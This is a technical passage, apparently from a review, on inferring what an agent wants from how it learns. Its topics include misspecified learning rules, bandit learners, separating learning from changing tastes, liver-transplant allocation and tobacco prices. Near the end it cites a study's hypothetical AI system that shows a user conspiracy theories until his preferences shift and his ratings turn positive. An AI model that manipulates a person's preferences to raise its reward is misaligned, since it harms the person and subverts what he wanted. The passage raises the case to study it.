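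Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' bound, the number of rounds can also grow with the cube of the number of actions. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces this to linear growth for learners that keep a separate record of what they learn under each signal from the observer.

An observer who can influence a learner only through its own moves in a game, without offering payments, cannot reliably exploit what it learns if it knows only that the learner has low regret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two possible payoff tables for the learner such that, for every strategy of the observer, some no-regret learner prevents the observer from doing so. The observer can recover the payoffs in some cases where it knows part of the learning rule, such as the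 form of the update and the step sizes.

### Learners that go on making mistakes

The second kind of learner that Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider follows a Boltzmann policy based on its own estimates of the rewards. The sum of the errors in these estimates over T rounds is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. The observer knows the policy's parameter β.

This learner usually has high regret. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and β = 1, it goes on losing 0.34 per round forever. The observer can use these lasting mistakes to infer how the worse actions compare.

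The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each action and infers the rewards from the logarithms of these frequencies, as it would for a Boltzmann expert. With a chosen level of confidence, the error in round t is at most

(2/κβ) √(2 ln(2kT/δ)/(t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(κ(t − 1)),

where κ is the smallest probability of any action, k is the number of actions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The first term comes from estimating probabilities from a limited number of choices. The second comes from the learner's own mistaken estimates. If f(t) is √t, both terms shrink roughly as 1/√t.

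The bound is loose. With β = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, its two terms are about 0.57 and 0.05. Their sum is larger than the gaps the observer wants to measure, although the actual sampling error would be around 0.02. With β = 5, the learner chooses westerns only 0.6% of the time, and the bound rises to about 5, even though rewards lie between 0 and 1. The count of errors also starts only after the learner has tried every action, which may take a long time with thousands of films.

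With several states, the observer does the same calculation in each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give less weight to errors in states the learner rarely visits, since the observer has little data there.

### The open conjectures

For the Boltzmann distance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method achieves a total error of at most a constant times β√(kT) with one state, and at most β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions with several states. They show that a method with a small Boltzmann distance would also have a small best-response distance, so they list both as open.

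A weaker version of the conjectured bounds already follows from the proved bound on the norm distance. If every predicted reward is within e of the truth, the action that looks best has a true reward at most 2e below the best action's, and the KL divergence between the two Boltzmann policies is at most 2βe. So if the average error goes to zero under the norm distance, it also goes to zero under the other two measures. The rate of convergence is still an open question. The proved bound contains 1/κ, which grows roughly exponentially with β, while the conjectured bounds grow only in proportion to β.

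The researchers also leave open whether their results extend to rewards that vary at random, as they do in most bandit problems.

### What the averaging throws away

The frequency method works because the learner's early behavior eventually makes up a negligible share of the record. Until then, that behavior distorts the estimate. Suppose a learner with β = 1 chooses at random for 1,000 rounds and then follows its final policy for another 1,000. The overall frequencies are about 0.420, 0.320 and 0.260, which imply gaps of 0.27 and 0.21 instead of the true 0.5 and 0.5. The second half alone would give the right gaps, up to sampling error.

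An observer who noticed the change halfway through could discard the first half, or use the change as evidence about what the learner had found out. The frequency method does neither, and its final estimate doesn't depend on the order of the 2,000 choices.

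## What happens when the observer assumes the wrong learning rule

An observer who knows only that a learner has low regret can infer little about how the learner's options compare. To infer more, the observer has to assume a particular learning rule. If that rule is wrong, the inferred reward can fit the behavior perfectly and still be highest for the wrong option.

### A perfect fit to the wrong rule

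Suppose a film viewer's true rewards for thrillers, comedies and westerns are now 1, 0.8 and 0, and the viewer chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. In each learning step, the viewer adds an amount proportional to the reward to the logarithm of each probability, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. A learner that is penalized for departing from its old policy learns this way.

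The observer wrongly assumes that the agent takes plain gradient steps on a softmax policy with a learning rate of 1. The parameter changes in such a step sum to zero, so the observer subtracts the average change from each change it sees. It then divides each result by the action's old probability.

| | Thrillers | Comedies | Westerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Old probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
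| Change, minus the average | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Inferred reward | 0.67 | 2 | −2 |

The observer concludes that the user likes comedies best. A gradient learner with the inferred rewards would make exactly the observed change, so the observer can't tell from the fit that the assumed learning rule is wrong. This is true of any single step, because the observer can adjust two reward gaps to match the step's two independent changes.

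The error shows up in the second step. The probabilities are now 0.757, 0.103 and 0.139, and their logarithms change by the same amounts as before. Dividing these changes by the new probabilities gives rewards of 0.53, 1.94 and −4.31. Comedies' lead over thrillers was 0.33 times their lead over westerns in the first step, and now it is 0.23 times. A different learning rate would multiply both leads by the same number, so it can't explain the drop. If the user's tastes have stayed the same, the gradient rule must be wrong.

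The observer needs precise data to notice this. With probabilities estimated from 1,000 choices per policy, the typical error in the first ratio would be about 0.17, more than the whole drop. Watching longer wouldn't correct the inferred favorite either. The observer ranks comedies above thrillers whenever the user picks them less than half as often, and this user picks comedies less and less often relative to thrillers.

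An observer who ignored learning and treated the user as a Boltzmann expert would have correctly ranked thrillers first, because the user chooses them most, but would have wrongly ranked westerns above comedies. The opposite mistake about the learning rule is also milder. If the user takes gradient steps and the observer assumes the other rule, the observer infers the right order but wrongly places comedies about halfway between thrillers and westerns.

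### Getting a parameter wrong

A wrong α in the exact LfL formula is the least harmful error because it only rescales the reward. An observer that assumes α = 0.7 when the true value is 0.3 multiplies every reward by 2.33. If it then trains with its own α, it also multiplies the entropy bonus by 2.33, so its best policy is the same as the learner's.

Giles and Chan tested a parameter, λ, that affects the learning itself. They used a family of learners between their Q-learner and their direct-evaluation learner, where λ sets how much the learner relies on the rewards it collected (λ = 1) rather than its own estimate of future reward (λ = 0). The observer had to find the true reward among 25 candidates in the 5×5 gridworld, starting with a probability of 4% for each.

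When the learner had λ = 0.5, observers that assumed any λ from 0 to 0.8 assigned at least 20% probability to the true reward after 181 trajectories. That is five times the initial 4%, though it can still leave most of the probability on wrong rewards. The final probability was close to 4% only when the assumed λ was furthest from the true one.

The observer did worse when it treated the learner as an expert, barely improving on 4%, as in the most extreme cases of a wrong λ. Its inferences were worst for the earliest trajectories and better for later ones, because the learner was approaching the policy the observer expected. Giles and Chan see this as a reason for the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before researchers record them.

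The observer did better in a test where it had to infer only one number. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, used the video game Lunar Lander, where a pilot must land on a pad, and had the observer infer the pad's horizontal position. The pilots were programs at different stages of training, but the observer assumed they were nearly optimal. Its error was small when a pilot behaved almost as assumed, and grew less than proportionally as the pilot's behavior moved further from that assumption. Even a clumsy pilot heads roughly toward the pad, whereas Giles and Chan's observer had to work out the values of two separate squares.

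Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. Many crashed before moving far enough sideways, because they misjudged gravity. The researchers fitted a policy to these flights and mixed it into the observer's model in growing proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model came to resemble the real players more closely.

### Bandit learners outside the assumed family

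Petriconi and colleagues recover a bandit learner's beliefs by assuming a known function v that links beliefs to choice probabilities. They also bound the average error for learners that only roughly fit this model. Let ε be the largest difference between the learner's choice probabilities and the assumed model's after the same history, and let ε̃ be the largest difference between their believed gaps. The new bound is ε̃ plus the earlier bound with ε in place of the error in the estimated probabilities.

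The first part shrinks as a no-regret learner runs longer, but ε̃ does not. For Thompson sampling, ε̃ is zero if the observer knows the learner's initial beliefs and the noise, because the learner then updates its beliefs exactly as the model does.

In one test, the learner used the cumulative normal distribution for v, while the observer inverted a different function that also rises from 0 to 1. The recovered gaps had some error, but it stayed bounded. The researchers take this as evidence that the method tolerates moderate errors in v.

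The example of the film user with standard deviations of 0.25 for thrillers and 0.5 for comedies shows that the test did not include the rounds in which the choice of v matters most.

| Probability of thrillers, comedies | Believed gap | Gap recovered with the wrong v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 2.32 | 7.30 |

The researchers inverted only rounds in which the chosen arm and the usual favorite each had a probability of at least 0.4. Only the first of these three cases would have counted. They also gave the observer the exact probabilities.

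Petriconi and colleagues tried three other randomized learners, including Thompson sampling, which gave the smallest errors of the three with two or four arms. They kept only the runs in which ε was less than half the threshold, as the bound requires, so the results describe learners that happened to stay close to the assumed family. In one setting with eight arms, only three of 100 runs of one algorithm qualified.

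### Learners that use another algorithm

Jacq and colleagues tested LfL on four kinds of learner in their small gridworld. The observer always assumed that the learner used soft policy improvement. In this gridworld, the best policy scores 5.68 and a uniformly random one scores −19.7.

| Learner's rule | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Improvements observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
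| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

Soft value iteration gradually improves its value estimates instead of computing the exact value of each policy. Jacq and colleagues conclude that LfL hardly depends on the learner's algorithm. But the observer did worst with the Q-learner, even though it saw far more policies from that learner than from any other.

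The last row is weak evidence because the researchers made the random improvements by mixing the uniform policy with the best policy in varying proportions, so the best action was the most likely one in every state. An observer could have done well by copying the most likely action in each state, without inferring anything from how the policy changed.

Ramponi and colleagues repeated the comparison in their own gridworld, replacing the random improvements with a policy-gradient learner. LOGEL recovered good reward weights from all four learners, although only one of them followed the gradient. LfL failed on the policy-gradient learner, and it needed more learning steps than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration. LOGEL had to find only five weights, one for each area of the grid, so there were fewer strange rewards it could fit to steps that didn't follow the gradient.

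### Why a wrong reward can score well

The gridworld tests of LfL and LOGEL measure how well an agent does with the inferred reward, so an observer who infers the wrong favorite can still look fairly successful. In the film example, an observer who wrongly infers that the user likes comedies best, and so always picks them, earns 0.8 per choice. The user earned 0.68 on average before the first learning step and 0.84 after it. On the scale Jacq and colleagues used for their robots, where 0 matches the learner's first policy and 1 its last, this observer would score 0.75.

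A good score is enough if the aim is to do the task well, but it matters less to a film service that wants to know what its users like, or to anyone who wants to predict what a learner will do when its options change. Giles and Chan found the clearest failure by directly measuring the probability of the true reward.

The learner's starting policy can also hide an error. If the film user had started by choosing each genre with probability 1/3, the gradient observer would have divided all three changes by the same number. The inferred rewards would have been 1.2, 0.6 and −1.8, and the gaps between them would have been in the right proportions. An observer can tell the two rules apart only after the learner has begun to favor some actions.

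### Which errors a model tolerates

An observer's model is misspecified if it does not contain the process that produced the behavior. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which of these errors are harmless. Under its strictest test, an error is harmless if the inferred reward always ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. For rewards r(s,a), this means the two may differ only by shaping and positive rescaling.

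The definition covers anything that depends on the reward, including a learning step. In the film example, the observer in effect subtracts the average from the true rewards and divides each result by the corresponding old probability. This is a harmless rescaling for every possible reward only if the old probabilities are all equal.

Skalse and Abate applied the test to the three usual models of an expert:

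- **Perfectly optimal behavior.** This model tolerates no error at all.
- **Boltzmann policies.** If β is wrong, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, but no other error is safe in this sense. The model passes a weaker test more easily. It finds the right best policy whenever the agent takes the best action most often in every state, which is why it found the film user's favorite.
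- **Entropy-regularized behavior.** The ranking of policies survives a wrong α and nothing else.

None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. For example, the hiker with γ = 0.9 can stop at the shelter (reward 0.5) or go on to the fork between the hut (1) and the dead end (0). An observer that believes γ is 0.95 can't distinguish these rewards from 0.5 for the shelter, −9.5 for going on, 11 for the hut and 10 for the dead end.

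| Route | First set, γ = 0.95 | Second set, γ = 0.95 | First set, γ = 0.9 | Second set, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hut | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the hiker's real discount factor, the second set makes the shelter the best choice. The observer cannot tell that it should avoid this set, because at γ = 0.95 the difference looks like harmless shaping. Watching the hiker learn does not solve the problem for a method such as LfL, whose reward formula also contains γ and does not determine the shaping term.

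### How large the errors can be

A yes-or-no test treats a slight error in the reward the same as a complete reversal. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), therefore measures the distance between two rewards. Skalse and Abate remove the shaping, scale both rewards to length 1 and take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the rewards are exact opposites. For the film user, it is 0.26. Their analysis suggests that even a very mild misspecification can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

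Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they begin with a bad case. They prove that when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, an arbitrarily small difference between the agent and the observer's model can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward. For any set of recorded actions, they construct an agent that, under some rewards, is far more likely than the model predicts to choose an action almost identical to a recorded one. This affects such a narrow range of actions that the agent's overall policy hardly differs from the model's. But the observer has recorded exactly those actions and misinterprets them as evidence about the reward.

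Such an agent is contrived, as the researchers point out. They then assume that behavior depends on the reward in a regular way, a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2/c) × average KL divergence between the real and the assumed policy,

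where c is larger if behavior responds more strongly to the reward. A better model of the agent then guarantees a lower limit on the error.

Two learning rules can make nearly identical predictions about a learner's next choice and still imply different favorites, because c can be tiny for learners. Starting from the film user's initial policy and true rewards, the two rules predict next policies with a KL divergence of only 0.025. If both rules take steps a tenth as large, the divergence falls to about 0.0004, but the inferred rewards are exactly as wrong as before because the observer divides the smaller changes by a smaller learning rate. Smaller steps also make behavior respond less to the reward, which lowers c. Both c and the divergence fall with the square of the step size, so the bound hardly changes.

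Skalse and Abate criticize the bound because its log-concavity assumption is largely unexamined and because it measures errors by the plain distance between rewards. By that measure, rewards of 0.01 and 0 for two films are close to rewards of 0 and 0.01, even though they imply opposite preferences. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity. In their experiments with simulated biases and human players, however, more accurate models consistently gave smaller errors.

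### Fitting the rule together with the reward

One response is to treat part of the learning rule as unknown. LOGEL already estimates a learning rate for each step together with the reward weights. This helps if only the step sizes are uncertain, but it wouldn't correct the gradient observer in the film example, who is wrong about how the old probabilities enter the rule.

An observer could instead try several rules and keep the one under which all the steps imply the same reward. For the film user, the correct rule gives gaps of 0.2 between thrillers and comedies and 0.8 between comedies and westerns at every step. LfL's last stage provides a partial check of this kind, because it fits a single reward to all the steps, with separate shaping for each. A large remaining error would suggest that the rule is wrong.

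A small remaining error is less informative. Suppose the observer divides the film user's changes by the square roots of the old probabilities, a compromise between the two rules. Comedies again come out as the favorite, by a narrow margin. Their lead over thrillers is 0.067 of their lead over westerns in the first step and 0.073 in the second. These ratios are close enough to pass almost any realistic check, even though comedies are not the user's true favorite.

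More data would eventually separate these particular rules, but no amount of data can separate some other explanations. The film user may like thrillers and raise the probabilities of films with high rewards, hate thrillers and raise the probabilities of films with low rewards, or have no preferences and follow a rule that makes thrillers more likely. LOGEL excludes the second explanation by requiring positive learning rates, which is an assumption about the learner rather than a finding from the data.

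In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem for behavior in general and proved that the simplest combination of a reward and a rule for acting on it need not be the true one. Skalse and Abate explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that an observer who infers both from the same behavior and favors joint simplicity always faces degenerate solutions, which fit the behavior without capturing what the agent wants. The observer needs an assumption or evidence from outside that behavior.

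### Learning from agents whose rewards are known

Such evidence could come from watching other agents whose rewards the observer knows. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind it. The network takes a set of trajectories and a state, and predicts the reward in that state. The observer doesn't have to specify how the agents choose or learn.

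With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predictions provably approach the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how likely each is given the behavior. This is the best an observer can do on average, but it does not resolve ambiguity in the behavior. If a user's choices fit rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 exactly as well as 1, 0 and 0.5, and both are equally common in the training data, the network will predict 1, 0.25 and 0.25.

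Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. The demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached toward the goal without picking anything up. Agents trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means no progress. Agents trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less.

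This took 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labeled with their rewards. In a harder version, where the demonstrating arm circled a wrong position, the score was 0.78 with the full training data but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labeled states per task. When the labeled states didn't cover some regions, the network sometimes gave high rewards to useless behavior there, and the new agents exploited the error.

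An earlier method by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) uses similar data to learn how agents act on their rewards, then searches for the reward that would produce the observed behavior. On the gridworld benchmark designed for that method, predicting the reward directly did at least as well as the method for every kind of agent tested and came close to the highest possible score.

The demonstrations in the robot experiments came from fixed kinds of behavior, not from agents that were improving. The network also pools the trajectories as an unordered set, so it would need a timestamp for each one to use the direction in which a learner's behavior changes.

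The proof requires the new agents to behave like those in the training data. An observer could collect training data from people by paying them known amounts for their choices, as Nisan and Noti did in their advertising experiment. But people may not learn which films they enjoy in the same way they learn which button earns the most coins. If they don't, the network will have learned the wrong rule for film users, and the observer will have no known film rewards to check it against.

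## Telling a learner from an agent whose values are changing

Nearly all the methods so far treat the learner's reward as fixed, although Krishnamurthy and Yin's observer can track one that jumps. But people's tastes change. Suppose a diner eats at the same restaurant every week. In spring they order curry 80% of the time and fish 20%, and by autumn the percentages have swapped. The diner may have learned that the fish is better, or may have come to like fish more. If they were learning, the spring orders were mistakes, but if their taste changed, the orders were right in both seasons.

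### Two explanations for any behavior

Let π₁, π₂, …, π_T be any sequence of policies that give every action some probability. An agent whose values change can produce this sequence without learning anything. Let the agent receive an entropy bonus with weight α, and let its reward at time t be

r_t(s,a) = α ln π_t(a|s).

The best policy for such an agent is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q is its soft Q-function, and the value of a state is

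V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α).

Suppose all values are 0 from the next time step on. Then Q(s,a) is the immediate reward, α ln π_t(a|s), and exp(Q(s,a)/α) is π_t(a|s). These probabilities sum to 1, so V(s) = α ln 1 = 0 at this time step too. By backward induction from the end of the record, every value is 0 and the best policy at each time is π_t. The result also holds for an agent that expects its present reward to last forever, because zero values solve that agent's equation and the equation has only one solution.

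A learner with a fixed reward can produce the same sequence of policies. For any reward, the learning rule could be to adopt π₂ after the first batch of experience, π₃ after the second, and so on. This rule is contrived, but a more natural example is a Boltzmann learner in a bandit with β = 1/α, which follows π_t if its reward estimates are α ln π_t. The estimates could have changed because of good and bad luck that the observer didn't see.

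The same numbers can reflect either changing rewards or changing estimates of one reward. For the diner with α = 1, the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 differ by 1.39. Perhaps curry was worth 1.39 more than fish in spring and 1.39 less in autumn. Or perhaps fish was worth 1.39 more all along, and the diner mistakenly believed the opposite in spring. A longer record of orders doesn't help, because both explanations fit any such record perfectly.

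Rawat and Rust describe the same difficulty in economics, where choices alone don't determine both preferences and beliefs. Economists often assume people's beliefs are correct and infer their preferences, but this assumption rules out a learner who starts with wrong beliefs. If the reward is known, researchers can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. With that reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and colleagues could infer what players believed about their serves.

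### Other evidence about the diner

If the diner switched soon after a run of good fish dinners, learning is the natural explanation. A switch after a month away, with no news about the restaurant, suggests a change of taste. The timing isn't conclusive, because experience can change tastes as well as beliefs. Someone who falls ill after eating a curry may dislike curry for years, even if they know a virus caused the illness.

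An observer can also watch what the diner does after losing a reason for switching. Suppose the diner started ordering fish when the menu described it as caught that morning, and the restaurant later admits that it was frozen. A diner who ordered fish only because of the menu should go back to curry, while one who has come to love fish will keep ordering it. This test works best early, because after twenty good fish dinners even a diner who was only learning has their own evidence that the fish is good.

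A diner who has learned only that one restaurant cooks fish well has no reason to order fish at another. Someone with a new taste for fish will probably order it there too, but so will someone who has always had that taste and only now discovered it. Observing the diner at a second restaurant therefore distinguishes a belief about one kitchen from a general liking for fish, but doesn't show whether the liking is new.

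Another clue is whether the changes shrink with experience. Suppose the diner's estimate for a dish is the average of all the times they have eaten it. A meal that turns out one point better than expected raises the estimate by 0.2 if it is the fifth, but by only 0.02 if it is the fiftieth. A taste that drifts at random doesn't slow down like this. However, a learner need not slow down either, since a diner who expects the restaurant to change chefs often should keep giving recent meals extra weight, and changes in taste can also slow as a person ages.

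### A comparison that uses the meals

To weigh such evidence, an observer can calculate how probable the record is under each explanation. Suppose the kitchen cooks 60% of meals well. A learner orders the same dish again with probability 0.8 after a well-cooked meal and 0.3 after a badly cooked one. A diner whose taste flips at random repeats the last order with probability 0.6, however the meal turned out. The observer sees ten reactions:

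| Last meal | Same dish again | Other dish |
|---|---|---|
| Well cooked | 5 | 1 |
| Badly cooked | 1 | 3 |

The learner produces this record with probability 0.8⁵ × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.0067, and the diner whose taste changes produces it with probability 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ = 0.0012. The record is about 5.6 times as probable for the learner. If the observer started out thinking the two explanations were equally likely, it should now be 85% sure that the diner is learning.

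An observer who saw only the orders could not tell the learner from the other diner. Averaged over good and bad meals, the learner repeats an order with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the other diner, so every sequence of orders is equally probable under both explanations.

The evidence is also weaker if the observer doesn't know the probabilities of repeating. If it treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the ratio falls from 5.6 to 2.75. The comparison is evidence only against a taste that changes independently of the meals. If a badly cooked fish makes the diner *like* fish less, the changing taste could produce the same reactions as learning, in which case the ratio would be 1.

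### Inferring a history of beliefs

In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) try to recover both an agent's true reward and how its beliefs about that reward changed from one decision to the next.

In a *contextual bandit*, each option has features that vary from round to round. When a donated liver becomes available, for example, the options are the patients on the waiting list, and the features include their age and test results. The value of an option is a weighted sum of its features. The agent doesn't know the true weights, and its belief about them is a normal distribution. In each round it draws a set of weights from this distribution and follows a Boltzmann policy based on them.

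The agent then receives a reward, which the observer can't see, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. With one feature x, noise variance σ² and a belief with mean μ and variance v, the update is

1/v′ = 1/v + x²/σ²,  μ′ = v′(μ/v + xr/σ²).

If the mean μ starts at 0, the other quantities start at 1, and x stays at 1, a first reward of 1 moves μ to 0.5. A second reward of 1 moves it to 0.67, so the belief changes less each time.

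The observer starts with a guess about the true weights and the agent's initial belief. It samples hidden rewards and weight draws that would make the recorded choices plausible, adjusts its guess to make those samples more probable, and repeats the two steps.

Hüyük and colleagues give a second method that doesn't assume any learning rule. It treats the average weights as a random walk, so small changes between decisions are more likely than large ones. It recovers a history of weights but no true reward. Hüyük and colleagues call the weights beliefs, but the mathematics would be the same for values that drift. Researchers have used a similar random walk to model how goals change in mice.

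They tested both methods on simulated agents that chose among real patients. The table gives the average error in the recovered weights. For comparison, it includes an observer that treats the agent as an expert with fixed weights and one that gives every feature the same weight.

| Simulated agent | Bayesian learner assumed | Random walk assumed | Fixed expert assumed | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
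| Bayesian learner | 0.140 | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.395 |
| Learns everything at once, halfway through | 0.234 | 0.150 | 0.262 | 0.238 |
| Improves steadily | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.238 |
| Improves, then gets worse | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.154 | 0.238 |

Assuming the right learning rule helped. When the agent changed suddenly, though, the Bayesian method did hardly better than equal weights.

In another simulation, doctors chose patients by waiting time, switched to a medical score when a new policy came in, and switched back when the policy ended. The doctors changed their criterion without learning anything about which patients would benefit. The random-walk method tracked both switches, with an error of 0.308, against 1.158 for the fixed-expert method. So the random-walk method works for changed aims as well as changed beliefs, but its output doesn't show which of the two has changed.

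### What changed in liver transplants

Hüyük and colleagues applied the random-walk method to US records of liver transplants. They sampled 2,500 donated organs and compared each recipient with two other patients waiting at the time. Eight features described each match, including three blood tests: creatinine, which reflects kidney function; INR, which measures clotting; and bilirubin, which the liver normally clears.

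INR was the least important feature in 2000. INR and creatinine both became much more important over the following years, became less important toward the end of the decade, and regained importance from 2015. Bilirubin gained importance only from about 2008.

These changes match the history of the allocation rules, although the method was given no information about that history. In 2002 the US introduced the MELD score, which ranks patients by how sick they are and gives the most weight to INR and creatinine. Doctors later used exceptions more often to give some patients, such as those with liver cancer, a higher priority than their blood tests would. In 2015 a cap limited those exceptions.

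A response to changing rules explains the fall and recovery better than the idea that doctors learned which patients most needed a liver. Doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what INR meant and then remembered it when the cap came in. Their choices don't show why the rules themselves changed. It may have been because of new medical knowledge, or because of a decision to put the sickest patients first instead of those who had waited longest.

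Patients' outcomes might have helped distinguish learning from changing values, as meal quality did for the diner. Hüyük and colleagues left survival out of the model because they would have had to assume how a death or a recovery changes a doctor's beliefs. They also left out waiting time, which they describe as the dominant factor before MELD, so the weights for 2000 cover only the other considerations. They say the method describes how an agent effectively behaves, not its real intentions.

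A change in the patients could also mislead an observer. In the simulations, T-REX treated later choices as better, and its estimates of the true weights had about three times the error of assuming equal weights. The researchers explain that patients who arrive later may be sicker, so outcomes can get worse even while the decisions improve.

### Learners that update in batches

*IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that keeps its policy fixed for a batch of decisions and then refits its weights to all the rewards so far, as a recommendation system might. The learner either adds a bonus for uncertain options, as in UCB, or draws its weights at random, as in Thompson sampling.

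The observer doesn't see the rewards, so it replaces each one with its expected value under the unknown true weights. Each choice then gives a linear inequality, because the chosen option's estimated value plus its bonus must be at least as high as any other option's. Of the weights that satisfy these inequalities, the observer picks those with the smallest sum of squares. This is a standard *quadratic program*, and solving it is much faster than repeatedly sampling the hidden rewards.

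The method assumes that the true weights never change. Suppose the diner has eaten each dish ten times and chooses curry for the next batch, then chooses fish after eating each dish twenty times. The bonuses for the two dishes are equal both times, so the first choice implies that curry is worth at least as much as fish, and the second implies the opposite. The observer concludes that the diner values them equally. But the diner may have had bad luck with the first ten fish dishes, which the method averages out, or may have changed their taste, which it can't represent.

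### Prices and tastes

Economists can use prices to test for a change of taste. Suppose that in spring curry and fish both cost £10, and a diner spends £50 a month on four curries and one fish. In autumn curry costs £8 and fish still costs £10, and the diner spends £48 a month on one curry and four fish. The diner could have bought the autumn meals in spring for the same £50, but chose the spring meals. In autumn the spring meals would have cost only £42, but the diner spent £6 more on the others. If the diner has any use for that £6, no stable taste explains both choices.

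Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, measure how much taste must have changed to remove such a contradiction. They let the value of one good shift over time:

u(q) = v(q) + a_t q₁,

where q lists the quantities bought, q₁ is the quantity of that good and a_t is the taste for it in period t. A fall in a_t affects purchases in the same way as a tax. The buyer acts as if the price were p₁ − a_t/λ_t, where λ_t is the value of an extra pound. In the example, the contradiction disappears if each curry feels at least £2 dearer in autumn than its price, because the spring meals would then seem to cost at least as much as the autumn ones.

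This gives a minimum change but no maximum. The researchers prove that if the quantity of one good differs in every period, a changing taste for that good alone can explain any record of prices and purchases, so the test can rule out a stable taste but not a changing one. The observer can always assign the good an imagined price so high that any basket with more of it seems more expensive, whatever else is in the basket, and then the comparisons can't contradict each other.

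Adams and colleagues applied the method to British tobacco purchases from 1980 to 2000, when tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods. They followed people who were 25 to 35 years old in 1980, split by education and by how much they spent on tobacco. The survey covered different households each time, so the researchers had to assume that people kept their rank within their education group.

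The higher price alone did not explain the fall in tobacco consumption in any of the six groups. Tastes shifted further from tobacco among more educated people. The difference between education groups was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy ones.

In this work, a change of taste means any change in what people will pay that prices don't explain. That includes changes caused by new information. In a 1996 survey, 80.6% of people said that smoking causes heart disease, far more than in 1984. A smoker who always wanted a long life, and cut down after hearing about the risk, has changed their beliefs and not their values. Adams and colleagues think the health information may have contributed to the change in taste they measured, but leave a formal test to later work.

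### What people infer from watching robots learn

People who watch a learner make the same kinds of judgment without a formal model. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of simulated robots in training and asked what was happening. They interviewed nine people about a program crossing a frozen lake, then gave 34 others a questionnaire about two robots. One robot had to clean up dirt without breaking vases, and the other had to push a box of medicine across a table. Each viewer saw clips from early, middle and late in training.

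The viewers' judgments of how much each robot had learned roughly followed its actual progress, but their ideas about its goals were less reliable. In the interviews, one person thought the program wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety.

In the larger study, viewers often said early on that the robot's goal was to learn about its surroundings, for example by mapping the room. By the last clips they hardly ever said so. Each robot had the same reward throughout, and none of it was for mapping, so many viewers mistook learning for a change of goal. The questions may have encouraged this, because viewers were asked after every clip what goals the robot had in that video.

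### When experience forms the values

The robots have a definite reward, because engineers wrote it. A diner who has never eaten fish may not already have a fixed liking for it to discover. If the liking forms as they eat, then learning what they like and coming to like it are the same process.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) doesn't separate learning from changing values. In its model, a person has a *cognitive state* θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. One example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. In the model, his reward function changes when he becomes a poet. A man with fixed values who had overestimated the pleasures of writing poetry would behave the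 same way.

An observer can always remove the change by including θ in the state. The rewards R_θ(s,a) then become a single fixed reward that depends on s, θ and a. People already treat hunger this way, as part of a person's state rather than a change in their values. Whether an agent's values are changing therefore depends partly on what the observer includes in the state.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle whose judgment should count. In another of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a believer who rates further exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive after three rounds, even though the original Bob would never have wanted it to start. They point out that with a different story, the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable,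 so the right choice may not follow from the mathematics.

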